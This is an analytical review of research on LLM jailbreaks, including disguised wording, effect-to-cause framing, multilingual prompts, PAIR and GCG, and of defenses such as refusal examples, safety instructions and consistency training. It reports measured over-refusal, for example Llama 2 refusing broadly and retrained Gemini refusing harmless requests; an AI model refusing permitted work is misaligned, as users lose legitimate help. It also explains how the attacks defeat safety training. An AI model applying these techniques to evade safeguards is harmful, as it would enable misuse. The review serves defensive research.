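The role-style and task-style safety instructions each helped every model when used alone. The role-style instruction raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate from 75.6% to 98.8%, and it helped even more in reasoning mode, where the model works through a problem before answering. Adding refusal examples to the task-style instruction undid much of its benefit for Qwen3-8B, although the result was still better than no defense.

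Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal examples strengthen role-style instructions and weaken task-style ones. The evidence that they strengthen role-style instructions is thin. The reported average gain of 2.2 points leaves out reasoning mode, where adding examples lowered the safe rate by 13.2 points. With reasoning mode included, the average is a loss of 0.9 points. The reported average for task-style instructions, a loss of 8.7 points, does include reasoning mode.

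The pattern weakens further across all four of their test collections. Adding examples, whether refusals or harmless questions and answers, had a negative average effect for both styles, ranging from −0.6 to −4.0 points, with standard deviations between 3.1 and 7.6. Developers have good reason to test a combination before using it, but the results don't support a general rule about which instructions to combine with examples.

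The proposed explanation is also doubtful. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples draw the model's attention away from a task-style instruction, and that longer examples reduce safety more. But three harmless questions and answers raised Qwen3-8B's safe rate from 93.1% to 97.8%, while three refusals lowered it. On Llama 2, only the harmless examples reduced safety. The content of the examples evidently matters as well as their length, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not look inside the models to check their explanation.

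The study also did not test refusal examples without a safety instruction, so it shows what the examples add to an instruction but not how well they work alone.

### Why instructions did better in the later tests

Several of these studies tested Llama 2 7B, which makes their results easier to compare. Nan Xu's instruction lowered the model's ASR on veiled expressions by only about two percentage points, and the self-reminder in Wei and colleagues' test lowered its ASR against PAIR from 26% to 25%. But the role-style instruction in Wang and colleagues' study cut the share of unsafe replies from 13.5% to 4.5%.

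The kind of attack is a likely reason for the difference. Veiled expressions and PAIR change the request itself, so a model has to work out what the user wants before an instruction to refuse can help. A persona or a demand for obedience leaves the request openly harmful and adds a competing instruction, which a firm safety instruction can counter.

The wording of the safety instruction may also matter. Both of Wang and colleagues' instructions order the model to refuse, but the example Nan Xu's team published for effect-to-cause attacks does not. Still, the self-reminder did poorly against PAIR, which suggests that better wording alone would not have made Xu's instruction effective on Llama 2.

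Newer models seem to make better use of such instructions. Self-reminders cut PAIR's success by more than two-thirds on Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, but by only one percentage point on Llama 2. These figures come from three research teams that used different judges, so the scoring may explain part of the difference. Mia and colleagues' judge counts an attack as successful only if the reply gives meaningful help, which the phrase list in Nan Xu's study cannot check.

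These later tests show that a safety instruction can be a useful defense on a well-trained model, which the earlier results gave little reason to expect. But none of them repeated the veiled expressions or effect-to-cause prompts from 2023, so they can't show that such an instruction would now stop those attacks.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

Wang and colleagues tested each defense against the same six attacks. Fixed attacks like these tend to make a defense look stronger than it is. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 published defenses by adapting their attacks to each one.

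Wei and colleagues also tested refusal examples against an attack adapted to them. They had GCG search for a new string with the refusals already in the prompt, which requires access to the model's internals. This attack succeeded against Vicuna 95% of the time without a defense and 75% of the time with two refusals. With the same two refusals, the transferred string, which took no account of the defense, had succeeded only 4% of the time. The refusals were more useful on Llama 2, where they cut the adapted attack's success rate from 38% to 20%, while a self-reminder cut it only to 36%.

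## What the result says about how safety training generalizes

Most of the models that Xu and colleagues attacked refused harmful requests in plain English but answered many of the same requests when they were disguised. One explanation is that safety training teaches a model to refuse certain kinds of wording without teaching it to recognize harm. The attacks' success is direct evidence about how safety training generalizes, but the failure of the two defenses is weaker evidence because they were prompts and involved no training.

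### Two ways safety training can fail

Alexander Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two explanations for why jailbreaks work. (Zeming Wei, whose team introduced refusal examples, is a different researcher.)

The first is mismatched generalization. A model learns from a much larger and more varied body of text than its safety training covers. It therefore learns to read some forms of input, such as text encoded in Base64, in which it was never trained to refuse harmful requests. When a harmful request arrives in one of these forms, the model answers it.

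The second is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these goals conflict. For instance, an attacker can tell the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic phrase. The model follows this instruction because it looks harmless, and a refusal is then an unlikely continuation. When the researchers changed the phrase to a simple greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers.

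Attacks built on these two ideas succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful requests the researchers tried on leading models of early 2023, including all 32 requests from the developers' own red teaming. The ideas are clearly useful for finding jailbreaks, but they are less certain as explanations of what happens inside a model, since a prompt can work for reasons its designer didn't have in mind.

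Alexander Wei and colleagues also argue that larger models won't solve the problem, because scale doesn't remove the conflict between objectives and gives a model new abilities that safety training has to cover. They conclude that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

### Where the three attacks fit

Multilingual attacks are the clearest case of mismatched generalization, and *Jailbroken* lists translation as an example. Xu and colleagues tested each model in the languages it supports, so the models could at least partly understand the requests. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's newest model, gave harmful answers in Punjabi, Gujarati and Kannada, as ChatGPT had.

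Another experiment in the study helps separate the effect of unfamiliar language from that of mental "overload". It used two-turn conversations that switched between English and another language. When a harmful question in the other language followed a harmless English exchange, the attack worked better than it did without a switch. When the switch went the other way and the harmful question came last in English, the models usually refused. If the switch itself caused the failures, the attack should have worked in both directions, so the language of the harmful question seems to matter more than the switch.

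Developers had reported that safety training carries over between languages, but Alexander Wei and colleagues urged caution about how far it does. Llama 2's attack success rate stayed low in every language tested, and the model refused in English when the user wrote in another language. Xu and colleagues attributed this to the model's general over-caution, so it may not show that safety training carries over. All these results come from 2023 models and are weak evidence of how often current models refuse in these languages.

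The results for veiled expressions also suggest mismatched generalization. Xu and colleagues noticed that heavily safety-trained models tend to refuse even harmless requests if they contain alarming words. They inferred that some models detect harm "mainly through surface-level word features". Their comparison of rewording methods supports this, since plain paraphrasing did not generally raise the success rate, but replacing the most sensitive word did. If any unfamiliar wording were enough to confuse the models, plain paraphrases should have worked too. This evidence is again limited because a model can answer some veiled requests harmlessly.

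Effect-to-cause prompts are weaker evidence about how safety training generalizes to unfamiliar inputs. They are in English and name the crime openly, and the paper describes the reasoning task as a "competing objective" for the model's safety checks. ChatGPT answered most of these prompts, which may be because it prioritized the reasoning task over safety or because the task's format was new to it. The experiment can't separate the two explanations.

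These prompts allow a rough check of the claim about scale. The larger Llama 2 model answered 43.5% of them and the smaller one 5.0%. The larger Vicuna model also answered more than the smaller one, 68.1% against 50.2%, but the larger Guanaco model answered fewer, 68.3% against 83.8%. Greater size clearly didn't solve the problem, though the larger model did worse in only two of these three families.

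### Why a failed defense says less than a successful attack

If a safety-trained model refuses a plain request but answers the same request in disguise, its training has failed to cover the disguise. But Xu and colleagues class Vicuna and Guanaco as having "no alignment", so neither can show safety training failing to generalize. At most, Vicuna shows that refusals learned by imitation can be fragile. Excluding these two models matters because the largest increases under the two defenses all occurred on them.

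A defense's failure is harder to interpret. The model may not have recognized the harm, or it may have recognized it and complied anyway. The added prompt may also have been badly worded, as the defensive instruction arguably was, or the phrase list may have misclassified the reply. The last two explanations are unrelated to how far safety training generalizes.

A defense that works is more informative. With two refusal examples, ChatGPT answered about half as many effect-to-cause prompts as before, although the model itself had not changed. Unless the examples made it more cautious about everything, it could already refuse those prompts but needed a cue. On veiled expressions, two examples cut the average for ChatGPT and the two Llama 2 models from 23.8% to 9.9% (own calculation). These results suggest that the models with the most safety training already had some of the refusal behavior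 they had failed to show.

### What Llama 2's fall to zero could mean

Llama 2 13B's fall to zero on effect-to-cause prompts seems to be the best example of such recovery, unless the refusal example simply made an over-cautious model refuse everything.

The two Llama 2 models did not refuse everything, since they still answered roughly one in ten of the veiled AdvBench requests when given the same single example. But they could have been refusing every effect-to-cause prompt regardless of its content.

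The MasterKey results suggest that the refusal examples added caution as well as restoring it. With no disguise and no defense, the two Llama 2 models answered 20.0% and 22.2% of the MasterKey questions, some of which are not clearly harmful. If the examples had only restored the models' behavior on plain requests, the models should still have answered about a fifth of the disguised questions. With two examples, they answered none. This isn't conclusive, because an effect-to-cause prompt describes a prosecution, which can make even an innocent question sound criminal.

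The results for both kinds of attack could also be explained by the examples making Llama 2 quicker to refuse prompts that contain alarming words. Effect-to-cause prompts keep the words that veiled expressions remove, so the examples would stop all of the effect-to-cause prompts and miss some of the veiled ones, which is what happened. In that case, the refusal of every effect-to-cause prompt would come from the same reliance on surface wording that makes veiled expressions work.

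To settle this, someone would have to give Llama 2 harmless puzzles in the effect-to-cause format, with the examples included, and count the refusals.

### How later papers used the study

Upadhayay, Behzadan and Karbasi (2024), in *Cognitive Overload Attack*, credit the study as earlier work and present their own attack as a more general version. Their attack obscures the spelling of a harmful question and places it after several unrelated tasks. They conclude that safety training "does not generalize well under cognitive overload", which seems to continue Nan Xu's argument.

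However, the conclusion is based on their own attack and the two failure modes from *Jailbroken*. Their summary of the earlier study covers its three attacks but not its defenses. For the failure modes, they mistakenly cite Zeming Wei's paper on refusal examples instead of *Jailbroken*, which is by a different Wei.

The evidence for overload is also mixed. The attack obscured the question's spelling at every level of load, so a success might come from the obscured spelling alone. On one set of 232 questions, Claude 3 Opus gave harmful answers to 213 at the lightest load. On a different set of 100, GPT-4 gave none at the two lightest loads and 42 at the next, which suggests the extra tasks sometimes matter. But the attack moved to a heavier load only after a lighter one had failed, so successes at heavier loads also reflect additional attempts.

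*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) also treats the study only as an attack. It attributes the attack to a mixture of mismatched generalization, competing objectives and poor robustness, which arises where safety training covers a type of harmful request too sparsely. The taxonomy puts word substitution under poor robustness, whereas *Jailbroken* puts it under mismatched generalization. This makes little practical difference here, since on either account the model saw too few versions of the request in training.

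The taxonomy mentions examples as a defense, but it cites Zeming Wei's paper, not the later, less favorable test. Neither of these papers uses the defense result, so they provide no evidence that it has influenced the debate about generalization. Two papers are a small sample, and others may have given it more weight.

### Training a model to ignore the disguise

If safety training fails because it covers too few versions of a request, developers can try to cover more. Consistency training does this by teaching a model to respond to a disguised request as it would to the plain one.

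Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two forms of consistency training in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*. For the output-level form, they collected harmful requests that a model refused when stated plainly but answered when disguised. They then trained the model to respond to the disguised version with its earlier refusal. This took only 830 to 1,330 training examples per model. For the activation-level form, they trained the model so that its internal activations on the disguised prompt matched those on the plain one.

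The table gives results, in percent, for two of the five models. The first two columns show how often jailbreaks succeeded on two test collections, so lower is better. The last two show how often the model answered harmless requests that look harmful, so higher is better.

| Model and training | ClearHarm attacks | WildguardTest attacks | XSTest answered | WildJailbreak answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
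| Gemini 2.5 Flash, before | 67.8 | 47.2 | 89.5 | 98.1 |
| Output-level | 2.9 | 8.4 | 77.9 | 73.1 |
| Activation-level | 52.2 | 24.0 | 81.4 | 95.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B, before | 76.4 | 55.5 | 93.0 | 97.1 |
| Output-level | 11.0 | 18.4 | 93.0 | 89.4 |
| Activation-level | 56.3 | 38.7 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Output-level training stopped most of the attacks, but Gemini 2.5 Flash then refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. The training caused much less over-refusal in Gemma 3 27B. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests to the training would reduce over-refusal, but they did not try this. The harmless test sets had only 86 and 105 requests, so the XSTest differences in particular are uncertain.

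The output-level method has the model imitate fixed replies, and it may learn their wording without learning when to refuse. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, had the model learn from its own current replies instead. The model receives the disguised request $\tilde{x}$ and writes a reply $y$. A frozen copy of the original model receives the plain request $x$ and scores how likely it would have been to write each successive word, or piece of a word, $y_t$. Training reduces the gap between the two:

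$$\delta_t = \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \tilde{x}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy, and $y_{<t}$ is the reply so far. Suppose the model begins its reply with "Sure", a word it gave a probability of 0.9. The frozen copy is about to refuse the plain request, so it gives "Sure" a probability of only 0.01. The gap is then $\ln 90$, or about 4.5, and training makes "Sure" less likely. If both give the word the same probability, the gap is zero.

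Han and colleagues trained three models on 100 harmful requests disguised as role-play or fictional scenarios. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model and gave it 40 attempts at each of 83 new requests. These are the percentages of requests on which it succeeded:

| Model | No defense | Output-level training | On-policy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 95 | 16.9 | 0.0 |
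| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 12.0 | 1.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's abstract and main text give different averages for the older, output-level method, but on-policy training comes close to zero throughout. This test was much harder than the one Nan Xu's team used on refusal examples, because the attacker could adapt to the defense.

However, the title understates the loss of ability by calling it "minimal." After on-policy jailbreak training, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 57.1% to 37.9% on graduate-level science questions and from 80.8% to 59.2% on mathematics problems. With the older method, the scores fell further, to 16.7% and 57.4%. The only result in the main text on over-refusal after jailbreak training is that the older method caused significantly more of it on gpt-oss-20b.

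These results show that refusals can extend to new requests when training includes disguised ones. They are weaker evidence about new kinds of disguise, because the on-policy training used only role-play and fictional scenarios, and the attacking model started from examples of the same kind. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (Shida, Imai and Kansa, 2026) found that combined attack techniques succeeded far more often than single ones against gpt-oss-20b, which had no consistency training. It concluded that safety training generalizes less broadly than a model's abilities do.

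Consistency training also needs a plain request that the model already refuses. MPT-7B-instruct rarely refused, so few requests would qualify. ChatGPT would have been a much better candidate, and a developer could pair each English request with its translations. Neither paper on consistency training describes trying this, so it is unclear whether the method would close the gap between languages.
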